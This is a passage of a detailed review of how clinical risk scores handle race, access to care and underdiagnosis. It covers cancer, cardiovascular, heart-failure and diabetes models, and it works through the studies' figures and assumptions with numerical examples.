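The missing histories therefore raise the risk of people without a recorded history by about 4%, whereas the study found 38% higher odds among Black participants. More extreme assumptions don't close the gap. If r is the risk without a family history, p the share of people who have one and s the share of those histories that reach the record, then

risk with no recorded history = r × [1 + p(1 − s)/(1 − ps)].

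Even if s is zero, so that the records miss every family history, the risk only reaches 1.10%.

Underreporting also does not explain why family history predicted so little for Black participants. In the worked case, people with a recorded history still have a 2% risk in both groups. That is 1.98 times the risk of other people in the well-recorded group and 1.90 times in the poorly recorded one, so the weight on family history would differ between the groups by a factor of about 0.96. The study estimated a factor of 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.87.

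False reports, such as a grandparent's stomach cancer remembered as a parent's bowel cancer, would weaken the signal faster. But even if half of the recorded histories in the poorly recorded group were mistaken, a recorded history would still raise the risk there by about 42%.

The researchers say that the higher odds among Black participants without a known family history probably have several causes, including differences in screening, access to care and environment. Family history remained less predictive for Black participants when the researchers added education, household income and health insurance status as inputs. The result also held when they treated "don't know" as a separate answer or as a yes, and when they counted only the cancers from the follow-up surveys or only those from the state registries. *Race Corrections in Clinical Algorithms Can Help Correct for Racial Disparities*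 (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2023), an earlier preprint of the study, reports the same result from a different type of model, which takes account of when each cancer appeared.

These checks are fairly convincing evidence that reported family history meant less for Black participants in this cohort. They do not show how much of the rise from 66.1% to 74.4% is due to poor family-history data and how much to everything else that goes with race. About 94% of Black participants had no known family history, and the general race term moved them up the ranking. If missing histories were the main cause, better questions in the clinic would make the race term unnecessary, but if Black patients face a higher risk for other reasons, a race-blind score would still underestimate it however good the histories became.

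Adjusting for race also disadvantages some individuals. Even when a Black woman knows for certain that her mother had colorectal cancer, the race-adjusted score gives that history almost no weight and ranks her below a White woman with the same history.

*Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* (2024) reports models that predict colorectal cancer and the growths most likely to become cancerous. Family history predicted these outcomes in patients of European ancestry (odds ratio 1.83), but the variable-selection procedure did not include it in the model for African American patients. Race made little difference (odds ratio 1.08, interval 0.75 to 1.54), so adding it as a general term would have changed few people's flags in that population.

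### Taking race out of other cancer scores

Some published cancer scores already include race as an input, and hospitals are under pressure to remove it. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* tests the effect of removing race, using data from 4,230 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer at Kaiser Permanente Southern California between 2008 and 2013. The score predicts whether the cancer will return, to help doctors decide how closely to monitor each patient. The cancer returned within three years in 13.8% of Black patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients, 12.5% of Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients and 9.5% of White patients.

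Khor and her co-authors compared a race-blind model with three that used race and ethnicity. The simplest added race and ethnicity as an input and let their effect vary with cancer stage. Another let race change the weight on every input, and the third fitted a separate model to each group.

Among Black patients, the race-blind model's predictions were too high for those at low risk and too low for those at high risk. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread correctly, was 1.51, and adding race in the simplest way brought it to 1.09. The two more elaborate models did worse overall, probably because some of the groups were too small. Among the 490 Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, the slope fell to 0.58 when race could change every weight.

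The table below shows how adding race changed flagging at a cut-off of 5% risk. Each cell gives the figure for the race-blind model, then the simplest race-adjusted one. The share flagged is calculated from the study's error rates and its figures on how many flagged patients had a recurrence.

| Patients | Flagged | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 72% → 67% | 96.9% → 92.1% | 69.1% → 64.1% | 62.7% → 60.4% |
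| Black | 69% → 78% | 91.7% → 93.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 72.5% → 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 73% → 78% | 88.0% → 90.8% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 65.2% → 66.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 68% → 84% | 90.0% → 98.4% | 64.4% → 81.9% | 65.7% → 67.5% |

Net benefit counts correctly flagged patients and subtracts those flagged unnecessarily, weighted by the harm of an unnecessary flag. It is given here as a percentage of its highest possible value. A 5% cut-off implies that missing one recurrence is as bad as 19 unnecessary flags. Among the 554 Black patients, adding race caught about one more recurrence but produced about 47 more unnecessary flags, so net benefit fell even though calibration improved.

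The paper concludes that omitting race can make a score less fair. Its calibration results support this, but its other results are more mixed. Adding race lowered the AUC for Black patients from 0.79 to 0.76 and widened the gap between the highest and lowest false positive rates from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. For Hispanic patients, flagging everyone had a higher net benefit (67.5%) than either model. Many of these differences are based on only a few recurrences, and the software identified recurrences from diagnosis codes and patterns of care, which may contain errors.

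A much larger study of breast cancer gives a firmer estimate of how many flags can depend on race. In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed race and ethnicity from a score that helps women decide how often to have a mammogram and whether to have extra imaging. Their data covered 931,186 women and almost 3.3 million screening mammograms, which were followed by 1,870 advanced cancers. The original score predicted the right number of cancers in every group. Without race and ethnicity, it predicted only 61% as many cancers as occurred among Black women screened annually, and 128% as many as occurred among Asian women.

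Removing race from the score cut the share of Black women classified as intermediate or high risk from 58.5% to 24.1%. Among Black women who developed advanced cancer, that share fell from 75.3% to 47.5%. Both shares rose for Asian women, from 3.4% to 10.2% among all of them and from 6.1% to 16.7% among those who developed advanced cancer. The overall AUC barely changed, from 0.682 to 0.677.

These women had all had a mammogram in the previous two and a half years, and the cancers were identified from pathology databases and tumour registries. Differences in who gets a diagnosis should therefore distort the target less than in most health records, so there is good reason to believe the higher risk among Black women is real. But advanced cancer is rare, and almost none of the women in the higher-risk categories develop it in the period the score covers. Keeping race means offering extra imaging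 to many more healthy Black women, which leads to false alarms and biopsies, and the score fails to flag 94% of the advanced cancers among Asian women. Kerlikowske and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and favour keeping race.

### Neighbourhood as a substitute for race

Some developers have replaced race with a measure of the patient's area. A US example is PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equations for estimating cardiovascular risk. Unlike the older equations, which were separate for each race, PREVENT does not use race. It offers the Social Deprivation Index, a score for the patient's zip code, as an optional input. Britain's QRISK calculator uses both deprivation and ethnicity. It has included an area measure of deprivation since 2007 and ethnicity since 2008.

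According to *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* (2025), PREVENT reduced eligibility for statins most among Black patients, and adding the deprivation index removed only part of the difference. The index lowered estimated risk only in patients who were not Black, so the gap narrowed at least partly because other patients' estimates fell. Because the cut-off for statins is a fixed level of risk, lower estimates for other patients do not make a Black patient just below it eligible. Even with the index, Black patients had the largest relative fall in estimated risk.

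The available data may understate how much the index can improve predictions. *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* (2026) notes that about 80% of the people whose data were used to develop the PREVENT equations were White, and that the developers fitted the version with the index to a smaller subset who had the data. Area measures are also coarse. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) rejects them for that reason and keeps race instead. In that cohort, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients had a cardiovascular event within three years. The paper estimates that removing race would understate an average Black patient's risk by about three percentage points. This is much smaller than the 15-point gap between the groups, so the other inputs already accounted for most of the gap.

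Results for breast cancer are more encouraging. *Improving breast cancer risk assessment with neighborhood indicators using a case-control study* (2026) compares three models: one using race and ethnicity, one using neighbourhood indicators, and one using both. Calibration patterns were similar overall, and the model using both was the best calibrated in most comparisons. Because the study selected patients by whether they had cancer, its results can be used to compare the models but not to establish whether any of them predicts the right level of risk in the population.

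Results also differ for scores that predict readmission. *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure* (2026) reports that adding individual and neighbourhood social factors changed overall discrimination only slightly for readmission or death within six months. *Leveraging a machine learning model to predict hospital readmission risk* (2026) reports that accuracy improved substantially and that the combined model was particularly useful for identifying high-risk patients from disadvantaged backgrounds. Differences in the models' original clinical inputs could explain some of the disagreement, because a social factor adds little if diagnoses and past admissions already carry the same information. The colorectal cancer study also showed that a small change in discrimination is a poor guide to how many patients gain or lose a high-risk flag.

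### Asking patients about their care and their illnesses

Race and neighbourhood are indirect measures of access to care. The All of Us Research Program, which collects health data from volunteers across the United States, asks participants directly whether they had trouble affording care or put it off in the past year. In a 2024 preprint, Zink, Luan and Chen linked the answers of 134,513 participants to their electronic health records. *Nature Health* published the study in 2026 as *Access to care affects electronic health record reliability and AI-driven disease prediction*.

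In the preprint, 42.9% of participants had trouble affording care and 34.6% had delayed it, and many had both problems. The remaining 46.4% had neither, which the researchers call standard care. Race was only a rough guide to access, since about 61% of Black participants and about 50% of White participants reported at least one of the problems. A score that used race as its only sign of poor access would miss the half of White participants who reported a problem and misclassify the almost 40% of Black participants who reported none.

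The researchers compared the illnesses that participants reported with those in their records. For 29 of 37 conditions, a reported diagnosis was missing from the records significantly more often among people who had delayed care or struggled to afford it. Among people who reported high blood pressure, the diagnosis was missing for 47% of those with poorer access and 41% of the rest. For depression, the figures were 64% and 60%.

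The differences are consistent but small compared with the overall amount of missing data. Records for participants with poorer access lacked an average of 2.0 diagnoses, compared with 1.7 for the others, but people with poorer access also reported more illnesses, so more could be missing. When the researchers compared like conditions, poor access lowered the chance that a reported illness was in the record by 1%, or 2% if they looked only at the past year. Much of the missing data must have other causes, such as the care at other institutions that Yang and colleagues describe. The gap can be wider in other populations. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* (2026) describes an asthma study in which 41% of the poorer children lacked relevant records, compared with 24% of the better-off children. The asthma models also made more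 errors for the poorer children.

Zink, Luan and Chen then trained a model to predict a new record of type 2 diabetes within two years, using the previous two years of each patient's record. The sample was 52,046 participants whose records did not yet show the disease. Sensitivity was 66.4% for people with standard care, 57.0% for those who had delayed care and 58.2% for those who had struggled to afford it.

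Adding an indicator of standard care as an input left the AUC unchanged and slightly raised sensitivity among people who had delayed care. Adding the illnesses that participants had reported did much more. Sensitivity among people who had struggled to afford care rose from 58.2% to 69.4%, and most or all of the gap with the standard-care group disappeared.

The preprint's estimates are less precise than they look. It gives an interval of 56.3% to 57.7% for sensitivity among people who had delayed care. But only 0.6% of the sample, about 310 people, developed recorded diabetes, and roughly 130 of them had delayed care. With so few cases, ordinary sampling error is about eight percentage points in either direction, so the 9.4-point gap between that group and the standard-care group could be mostly chance. Adding self-reported conditions correctly flagged about 18 more people. This improvement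 is less exposed to chance than the gap between groups because it compares two models on the same patients.

The result also depends on the cut-off, which differed between models because the researchers set it wherever sensitivity minus the false positive rate was highest. The AUC rose for both groups with poorer access, but the increases weren't statistically significant, so the ranking of patients may have improved less than the jump in sensitivity suggests. A clinic with a fixed number of places can't lower its cut-off to match, so it might see a smaller gain.

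The model may have partly learned to identify people who already had type 2 diabetes, since the self-reported conditions it used included that diagnosis. Someone whose diabetes was missing from their record would have stayed in the sample, then counted as a new case when a doctor entered the diagnosis. Their own survey answer would predict that entry very well. Finding such people is useful to a clinic, but it is easier than predicting who will develop diabetes.

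Even so, asking patients has an advantage over using race or neighbourhood, because it fills in the individual's own missing information. A White farmhand with unrecorded high blood pressure benefits as much as anyone else. But most clinics don't have patients' own reports, as Zink, Luan and Chen acknowledge, and the people who rarely come in may also be the hardest to survey.

### When the recorded outcome is also wrong

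Adding race can also lower the scores of the patients it was meant to help. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (2026) examines a model that predicts which emergency patients will be admitted. When race was added as an input, sensitivity fell from 53.5% to 43.2% for Black patients and from 48.9% to 38.9% for Hispanic patients, but rose from 64.7% to 65.4% for White patients. Overall accuracy with and without race was the same to four decimal places.

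The model had learned that hospitals admitted Black and Hispanic patients less often than otherwise similar White patients. One possible reason is that people without a regular doctor may go to the emergency department with milder problems, so fewer of them need a bed. That would not be a problem for the score. The other possible reason is that doctors were less likely to admit Black and Hispanic patients who were just as ill. In that case the score would repeat the doctors' error, and including race would make it repeat the error more closely. Admissions data can't distinguish between the two reasons, because they record a patient who was wrongly sent home the same way as one who was well enough to leave.

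A simple example shows when adding an input becomes harmful. Two equally large groups of people have identical records, but one group lives near a clinic and the other lives far away. The true risk of disease is 10% in the nearby group and 12% in the distant group. If doctors diagnose every case, a score without location predicts 11% for everyone, and adding location corrects this to 10% and 12%.

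Now suppose that doctors diagnose 90% of cases among people nearby but only 60% among those far away. The recorded rates are 9.0% and 7.2%. Without location, the score gives everyone 8.1%, which is too low but treats the groups equally. With location, it ranks people nearby above those far away, who are in fact more often ill. If doctors diagnosed 80% of the distant cases, the recorded rates would be 9.0% and 9.6%, and including location would again rank the groups correctly but understate the difference between them.

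In general, a score with the added input predicts each group's true risk multiplied by the share of cases that doctors find. It ranks the groups correctly only if underdiagnosis in the higher-risk group is too small to cancel out that group's extra risk. So adding race or access helps when the other inputs are faulty and the target is sound, but it can do harm when the target is faulty.

The cancer studies are a favourable case under this rule because registries, death records and pathology reports capture most cancers. Hospital admission and medical cost are unfavourable cases because both depend directly on how much care a patient receives, and the theorem about leaving inputs out applies to them.

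The diabetes model is harder to interpret, because it predicts a diagnosis in the same records that miss so many other illnesses. After adjustment for age, 7.7% of All of Us participants with standard care said they had type 2 diabetes, compared with 11.4% of those who had delayed care and 12.5% of those who had struggled to afford it. The rates of new diagnoses in the records differed much less, at 0.6% for people with standard care and 0.7% for each of the other groups. The comparison is rough, because the people with poorer access were younger and the recorded figures are not adjusted for age. But if doctors are missing diabetes in people who put off care, adding the access indicator could do little to raise their scores, and the model's measured sensitivity was already too high.

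## Modelling how and when patients reach care

A developer can also model how illness leads to the visits and test results in a medical record, letting that process differ between groups of patients. The developer then works backwards from the record to estimate each patient's latent severity, their underlying degree of illness, which nobody observes directly.

Chiang and colleagues built a model of this kind for diseases that get worse over time and applied it to heart failure (final version 2025). The model allows for late first visits, infrequent follow-up, and disease that worsens faster in some groups even while they are receiving care.

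### Severity, tests and visits

The model assumes that severity changes in a straight line:

Z_t = Z_0 + R·t,

where t is the time since the patient's first visit, Z_0 is severity at that visit and R is the rate at which the disease progresses.

Test results depend on severity, with some random variation:

X_t = F·Z_t + b + noise.

X_t is the set of measurements at a visit. For each measurement, b is its average value when severity is zero, and F is how much it changes when severity rises by one unit. The noise covers measurement error and day-to-day fluctuation, and some measurements are noisier than others. Blood pressure varies for many reasons besides heart failure, so a single reading changes the estimate of severity only a little.

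Visits follow a Poisson process, which means that they happen at random but at an average rate, λ_t, that can change over time:

log λ_t = β_0 + β_Z·Z_t + β_A.

Here β_0 sets the overall rate, β_Z reflects how much more often people seek care when they are sicker, and β_A raises or lowers the rate for the patient's group at any given severity. Because the formula gives the logarithm of the rate, β_A multiplies the rate itself by e^β_A. If β_A is −0.11, for example, the group has about 90% as many visits as the reference group at the same severity (e^−0.11 ≈ 0.90).

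Groups can differ in β_A and in the average and spread of both Z_0 and R. The other parameters are the same for everyone, so a given severity produces the same average test results in every group. In the heart failure study, the groups were racial and ethnic, but Chiang and colleagues note that the method can also use other categories and continuous measures. A health system could use distance from the hospital instead of race, for example.

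To fit the model, the researchers made loose assumptions about the plausible range of each parameter, then used software to search for the values that best matched the tests and visits together.

### Estimating something nobody has measured

When severity is unobserved, two quite different explanations might fit the same records equally well. A model is identifiable if every set of parameter values implies a different pattern of data, which rules this out. Chiang and colleagues prove that their model is identifiable.

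Severity has no natural unit, so they first set a scale on which White patients' severity at the first visit has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They also set its direction, by requiring ejection fraction to fall as severity rises. (Ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the heart's main chamber that it pumps out with each beat.)

The proof then works through the parameters in order. Among White patients at their first visit, the average of each test gives b. Two tests are related to each other only through severity, so their covariance is the product of their F values. With three tests, this is enough to work out each F:

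F_1² = Cov(X_1, X_2) × Cov(X_1, X_3) / Cov(X_2, X_3).

The remaining variance is noise. Once F and b are fixed, another group's average results at the first visit show how severe its disease was on arrival, and its later results show how fast the disease progresses. β_A is the difference in how often the groups visit at the same severity.

All of this relies on the tests having the same relationship with severity in every group. Suppose Black patients have worse results at their first visit. They might be sicker, or the tests might give worse results for Black patients than for equally sick patients in other groups. A model that allowed both explanations for every test would not be identifiable, as Chiang and colleagues acknowledge, because the data could not distinguish between them.

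### Why the same test result can mean different severity

Suppose that severity at the first visit averages 0 in one group and 0.22 in another, with a variance of 1 in both. (The heart failure study estimated a gap of 0.22 between White and Black patients.) Each patient has one test, and the result equals their severity plus noise that also has a variance of 1. Because severity and noise have the same variance, the best estimate of a patient's severity is halfway between their group's average and their test result.

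Suppose two patients, one from each group, both have a test result of 1. Their estimated severities are (0 + 1)/2 = 0.50 and (0.22 + 1)/2 = 0.61. A cut-off of 0.55 flags only the patient whose group tends to reach care later in the disease. Whether a health service should treat these patients differently because of their race is a separate ethical question.

The group average matters less as a patient's results accumulate. If each patient had four results averaging 1 and their severity had not changed, the estimates would be 0.80 and 0.84, and the cut-off would flag both. The adjustment therefore most affects people with few tests, who will often include those with poor access.

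A model without groups would use a single average and give both patients the same estimate. Chiang and colleagues prove that this leads to errors in a predictable direction. If a group tends to have more severe disease at the first visit, a model that ignores the difference will underestimate its members' severity:

E[Z_t | X_t] < E[Z_t | X_t, A = a],

where A = a means that the patient belongs to that group. The model will also overestimate the severity of groups that arrive earlier. The same holds for groups whose disease progresses faster or slower than average. "Tends to" has a strict meaning in these theorems. The group's share of patients must keep rising as severity, or the rate of progression, rises.

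A third theorem is about visits to the doctor. Suppose that half of the patients in a city and half of those in a rural area have severe disease, and the rest have mild disease. In a given month, 60% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild cases in the city see a doctor, compared with 40% and 10% in the rural area. Among patients who saw a doctor, 75% in the city and 80% in the rural area have severe disease. Among those who didn't, the figures are 33% and 40%. A rural patient is therefore more likely than a city patient to be severely ill, whether or not they saw a doctor.

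The theorem is stated for any group that visits less often at every level of severity, but the part about patients who do visit is not always true. If rural patients visited half as often as city patients, at 30% for those with severe disease and 10% for the rest, then 75% of those who visited would have severe disease, the same as in the city. The inequality holds under the model's formula for visits, but almost all of the correction then comes from the gaps between visits.

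Each proof also covers only one difference between groups and assumes that any other differences are absent or disadvantage the same group. If a group arrived late but then had more follow-up than average, the two errors could partly cancel.

### How large the errors were in simulations

Chiang and colleagues next created artificial datasets, each with 1,000 patients in two groups, in which they knew every patient's true severity. They fitted the full model and three reduced models, each of which ignored one difference between the groups. In the table, the underserved group for each reduced model is the one at a disadvantage on the difference that the model ignores. For the full model, it is the group with higher initial severity. Errors are in the model's units of severity.

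| Model | Average error, underserved group | Average error, other group | Correlation with true severity (underserved, other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | −0.02 | +0.01 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Ignores initial severity | −0.89 | +1.02 | 0.72, 0.73 |
| Ignores rate of progression | −0.04 | +0.20 | 0.99, 0.90 |
| Ignores visit frequency | −0.37 | +0.33 | 0.94, 0.97 |

The errors match the theorems in direction, but they are probably much larger than they would be in a real hospital. The researchers drew the gap in initial severity from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4, so about half of the simulated gaps were bigger than 2.7. The largest racial gap they highlight among real patients was 0.27. Visit rates also differed far more between the simulated groups than between the real ones.

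The artificial data came from the same equations as the model. The simulations therefore show that the method recovers severity when its assumptions are true, but they can't test the assumptions.

### Heart failure patients in New York

The real data came from Weill Cornell Medical Center between 2012 and 2020. The 2,942 patients had heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, in which the heart pumps too little blood with each beat. The model used four measurements: ejection fraction, systolic blood pressure, heart rate and BNP, a hormone the heart releases under strain.

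Estimated severity at the first visit was 0.22 units higher for Black patients than for White patients, and 0.27 units higher for Asian patients. The researchers converted these gaps into years using the average rise in severity, which was 0.62 units over 8.5 years, the length of the longest record. At that rate, Black patients had their first visit 3.0 years later in the course of the disease than White patients, and Asian patients had theirs 3.8 years later.

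"Later" here means at a later stage of disease, not at an older age. Northwestern University's *Black adults face heart failure nearly 14 years earlier than white patients* reports that, among more than 42,000 US patients, the average age at first hospitalisation for heart failure was 60.1 for Black patients and 73.6 for White patients. A Black patient could easily be younger than a White patient at the first visit and still have more advanced disease.

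The conversion into years is rough because it assumes everyone's disease progresses at the same steady rate. If severity rose twice as fast in the early years, the same gaps would represent half as much time.

Black patients also had 10% fewer visits than White patients at the same severity. A visit counted only if it included a measurement of ejection fraction or BNP, so part of this difference could arise because doctors ordered fewer tests for Black patients who did come in. Visits to other hospitals are missing too, although the researchers tried to limit the data to patients who got most of their heart care in the same hospital system.

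To see who would be flagged, the researchers ranked all visits by estimated severity and called the top quarter high-risk, first using the full model and then a reduced model that had no differences between groups. The full model placed a significantly larger share of Black and Hispanic patients' visits in the top quarter, which pushed other visits out of it. The paper shows these shares in a chart without giving the numbers, so it is hard to tell how many flags changed.

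### How far to trust the new ranking

Nobody observed the true severity of these patients, so the change in who is flagged as high-risk is a difference between two models. The change was also largely predictable, because once the full model had estimated that Black patients arrive sicker and visit less often, the theorems implied that it would give them higher severity estimates than the reduced model did. The change is therefore not separate evidence that the new ranking is more accurate.

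A better test would be whether the full model more accurately predicts which patients die or go into hospital. Chiang and colleagues instead tested forecasts of the four measurements, using each patient's first three years of data to predict later results and leaving out the information on visits. For ejection fraction and BNP, the model's average error was 28%. Fitting a separate straight line to each patient's results was less accurate, with an error of 39%, but assuming that the latest result would stay the same was more accurate than the model, with an error of 22%. The researchers point out that forecasting was not the model's main purpose.

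The study also left out many of the people for whom access matters most. It included only patients with at least two ejection fraction or BNP results six months or more apart. This makes the records more likely to be reasonably complete, but it excludes anyone who came once and never returned or who died within six months of a first test. If these exclusions fell more heavily on groups with poor access, the real gaps in first visits and follow-up are larger than the study found.

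The high-risk quarter is made up of visits rather than patients, so someone with eight high-severity visits counts eight times as much as an equally ill person who came once. A care programme enrols people, so it would need one estimate per patient on the day it filled its places. The effect on the racial mix of enrolled patients could be larger or smaller than the effect on visits.

### Whether BNP means the same in every group

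The model requires a given test result to indicate the same severity in every patient group. This is doubtful for BNP. *Biomarkers for the diagnosis and management of heart failure* lists many factors besides heart failure that affect levels of BNP and related hormones, including kidney disease and old age, which raise them, and obesity, which lowers them.

Levels also differ by race in people without heart failure. Much of the evidence concerns NT-proBNP, a fragment the heart releases along with BNP, which doctors use for the same purpose. The biomarker review cites a study of 3,148 people in Dallas without major cardiovascular disease, in which median NT-proBNP was 24 ng/L in Black participants, 30 in Hispanic participants and 32 in White participants. *Racial/ethnic differences in circulating natriuretic peptide levels*, which uses data from a diabetes prevention study, reports medians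 of 24.8 for African American, 26.9 for Asian, 28.0 for Hispanic and 34.8 for White participants.

Similar differences appear among people who do have heart failure. Gangavelli, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Racial differences in low natriuretic peptide levels*, studied 31,704 patients in hospital with the condition. About 9% had an unexpectedly low BNP, below 50 pg/mL, and the adjusted odds of this were 53% higher for Black patients. *Race- and Ethnicity-Related Differences in Heart Failure With Preserved Ejection Fraction* reports a median NT-proBNP of 460 pg/mL in Black patients, 1,244 in White patients and 1,123 in Asian patients. Those patients had a different type of heart failure from the one in the New York study, and the Black patients may have been less ill or more often obese, so not all of the gap can be attributed to race.

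The evidence for racial differences is weaker for BNP than for NT-proBNP. *Differences in natriuretic peptide response in self-identified white and black individuals* (Shetty, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 healthy adults aged 18 to 40. Median BNP at rest was almost the same in Black and White participants (16 and 15 ng/L), and it rose by about 60% in both groups after exercise. NT-proBNP rose by 11% in Black participants and 23% in White participants. But Chiang and colleagues used both hormones and divided every NT-proBNP result by 6.25 to convert it to BNP, so racial differences in NT-proBNP would have entered their data.

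If Black patients have lower levels at the same severity, the model underestimates how ill they are, and the true gap at the first visit is larger than 0.22. Blood pressure could add to this error, because the model treats low systolic pressure as a sign of worse heart failure and Black people tend to have higher blood pressure for other reasons. In the diabetes prevention study, median systolic pressure was 127 mmHg among African American participants and 123 mmHg among White participants.

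Kidney disease would have the opposite effect, because it raises BNP. When Gangavelli and colleagues simulated who would qualify for a heart failure trial, the entry rules disproportionately excluded Black patients, and the kidney function rule had the largest effect. If kidney disease was also more common among the Black patients in New York, their heart failure could look worse than it was. On balance, the evidence suggests the model understates how severe Black patients' heart failure is, but nobody has measured the net effect in this cohort.

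Chiang and colleagues could partly check the assumption with the data they have. If a group simply arrives sicker, each of its four average measurements should differ from White patients' average in proportion to that measurement's F value. The researchers could let average BNP differ by group in the model, use the other three measurements to compare severity, and see whether the gap of 0.22 remained. The comparison would then depend mostly on ejection fraction, because blood pressure and heart rate are weak signals of severity. They do not report such a check.

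### Correcting for unequal testing

Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, also treat illness as hidden, but they do so to correct the outcome that an ordinary risk score is trained to predict. In their model, each person has no disease, early disease or late disease, and can only progress from one stage to the next. At each time step, a person may have a test that reveals their stage. People in the under-tested group are less likely to be tested unless their disease is late. This is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes over time and occasionally produces a visible result.

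The main clue to unequal testing is how advanced the disease is at diagnosis. In the researchers' simulation, people with early disease had a 10% chance of a test at each step in the well-tested group and 5% in the under-tested group. People with late disease had a 30% chance in both groups. Early disease became late at a rate of 10% per step. With enough follow-up, doctors would catch about half of cases early in the well-tested group and about a third in the under-tested one.

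The model uses these differences to estimate the probability that each undiagnosed person in the under-tested group would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested them at the other group's rate. The researchers use these probabilities to add simulated diagnoses to the data, then train a normal risk score on the expanded data. The score keeps any real difference in risk between the groups but should remove the apparent difference caused by unequal testing.

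In the simulation, a standard score predicted too few cases in the under-tested group. The correction lowered the ratio of actual to predicted cases from 1.34 to 1.02. The researchers then applied the method to chronic kidney disease in UK health records, where the ratio fell from 1.55 to 1.01. Nobody can observe the diagnoses that people would have had with more testing, so the 1.01 depends on the model's own estimates.

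In the kidney study, the under-tested group was people without diabetes. People with diabetes had about ten times the odds of having a urine test for kidney damage in a six-month period, because doctors monitor them closely. The study therefore corrected for differences in routine monitoring rather than poor access, although the same equations could include deprivation or ethnicity.

To make up for the missing tests, the model assumes that tests are never wrong, that early disease turns into late disease at the same speed in every group, and that people with late disease are equally likely to get a test whatever their group. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues relaxed the first two assumptions in further simulations, and the corrected score was still better calibrated than the standard one. None of their four scenarios relaxed the third assumption. It is the most doubtful of the three for people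 with poor access, because someone who lives hours from a hospital may go without a test even when very ill.

### Patients who were never tested

Many risk scores are trained only on patients who were tested, because the others have no result. The scores can be misleading when doctors decide whom to test using information that isn't in the data. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes this problem for scores that use electrocardiograms (ECGs) to predict acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. Suppose doctors send patients with normal ECGs for further tests only if the patients look very unwell. Many of the patients they send will have the syndrome, and a score trained on them could treat a normal ECG as a warning sign.

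Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, model the decision to test alongside the disease. Each person has a level of risk

r = X·β_Y + U,

where X is the recorded information and U is whatever affected both the person's risk and the decision to test but did not reach the record, such as visible pain. Then

P(disease) = sigmoid(r) and P(test) = sigmoid(α·r + X·β_Δ),

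where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The parameter α is how closely testing follows risk. The β_Δ terms are everything else that makes a test more or less likely, including screening policies and unequal access.

The data alone put no limit on how many untested people could be ill. Balachandar and colleagues therefore assume that researchers know how common the disease is in the whole population. They also assume that doctors and patients judge risk reasonably well, so that some recorded features affect testing only through risk. They do not apply this second assumption to age, genetic risk, race or socioeconomic status, because screening rules, missing genetic information and unequal access could affect who gets tested.

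The researchers tested the method on 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and about 3% of those women had a diagnosis of breast cancer. The researchers set the overall rate at 2%, which implies a rate of about 1% among the untested women, since (2% − 0.51 × 3%)/0.49 ≈ 1%. Only 0.05% of untested women had a recorded diagnosis, so a score that counted the rest of them as healthy would greatly underestimate the risk for untested women.

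When the researchers left out the assumption about the overall rate, the model estimated that breast cancer risk rises with age and then falls, which contradicts earlier research. In the UK, routine screening starts at about 50, so the younger women who have a mammogram tend to be at unusually high risk. Fixing the overall rate kept the model from assigning a similar risk to untested young women.

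Unlike the heart failure study, this one checked its risk estimates against real outcomes. Among untested women who attended a later follow-up visit, 4.1% of those in the top fifth of estimated risk had breast cancer in the follow-up period, compared with 1.6% of those in the bottom fifth. The check covers only women who came back, and they may have had better access to care than those who did not.

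A single national rate also can't show how the missing cases divide between groups. The model's estimates suggested that Black and Asian women had fewer mammograms than their risk warranted, but there were too few of these women to rule out chance. And if doctors miss many cases nationwide, a national rate based on diagnoses will be too low.

### Conditions that go unreported

Some conditions go unrecorded even when patients see a doctor. For instance, clinicians are thought to identify only about a quarter of cases of intimate partner violence, and the share varies by race. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson, 2024) presents a method for estimating how much more common such a condition is in one group than in another. An earlier version, *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021), gives the derivation.

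The method makes three assumptions: everyone with a recorded diagnosis really has the condition, clinicians miss cases at random within each group, and people with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition whichever group they belong to. It follows that

P(diagnosis | symptoms, group) = P(condition | symptoms) × c,

where c is the share of true cases that clinicians diagnose in that group.

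Suppose the only sign of a condition is a certain pattern of injuries, which 10% of people in group A and 30% in group B have, and that people with the pattern are equally likely to have the condition in either group. Clinicians record a diagnosis for 8% of people with the pattern in group A and 4% in group B. The recorded rates are therefore 0.8% and 1.2%, so the condition looks 1.5 times as common in group B. But it is actually three times as common there, because the pattern is three times as common, and clinicians must be finding cases half as often in group B. This calculation gives the ratio between the true rates, but not the true rate in either group.

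Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the method estimated that partner violence was more common in women who were unmarried, on Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) or from racial minorities, in line with earlier research. The method can't give an individual's actual risk, but it could still use symptoms to rank people by risk, because its probabilities are all off by the same unknown factor, which doesn't change their order.

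The assumption about symptoms is close to the one that BNP puts in doubt in the heart failure model. When the assumption fails, the direction of the error may still be known. If the same symptoms are a stronger sign of the condition in the group where it is more common, the method underestimates the gap between the groups, so its result is a lower limit. Shanmugam and Pierson also suggest checking whether a more flexible model fits the diagnoses better and whether predictions are calibrated in each group. These checks would miss the failure if the symptoms were, say, twice as strong a sign of the condition in one group at every level, because the method would count the difference as better diagnosis and the model would fit perfectly.

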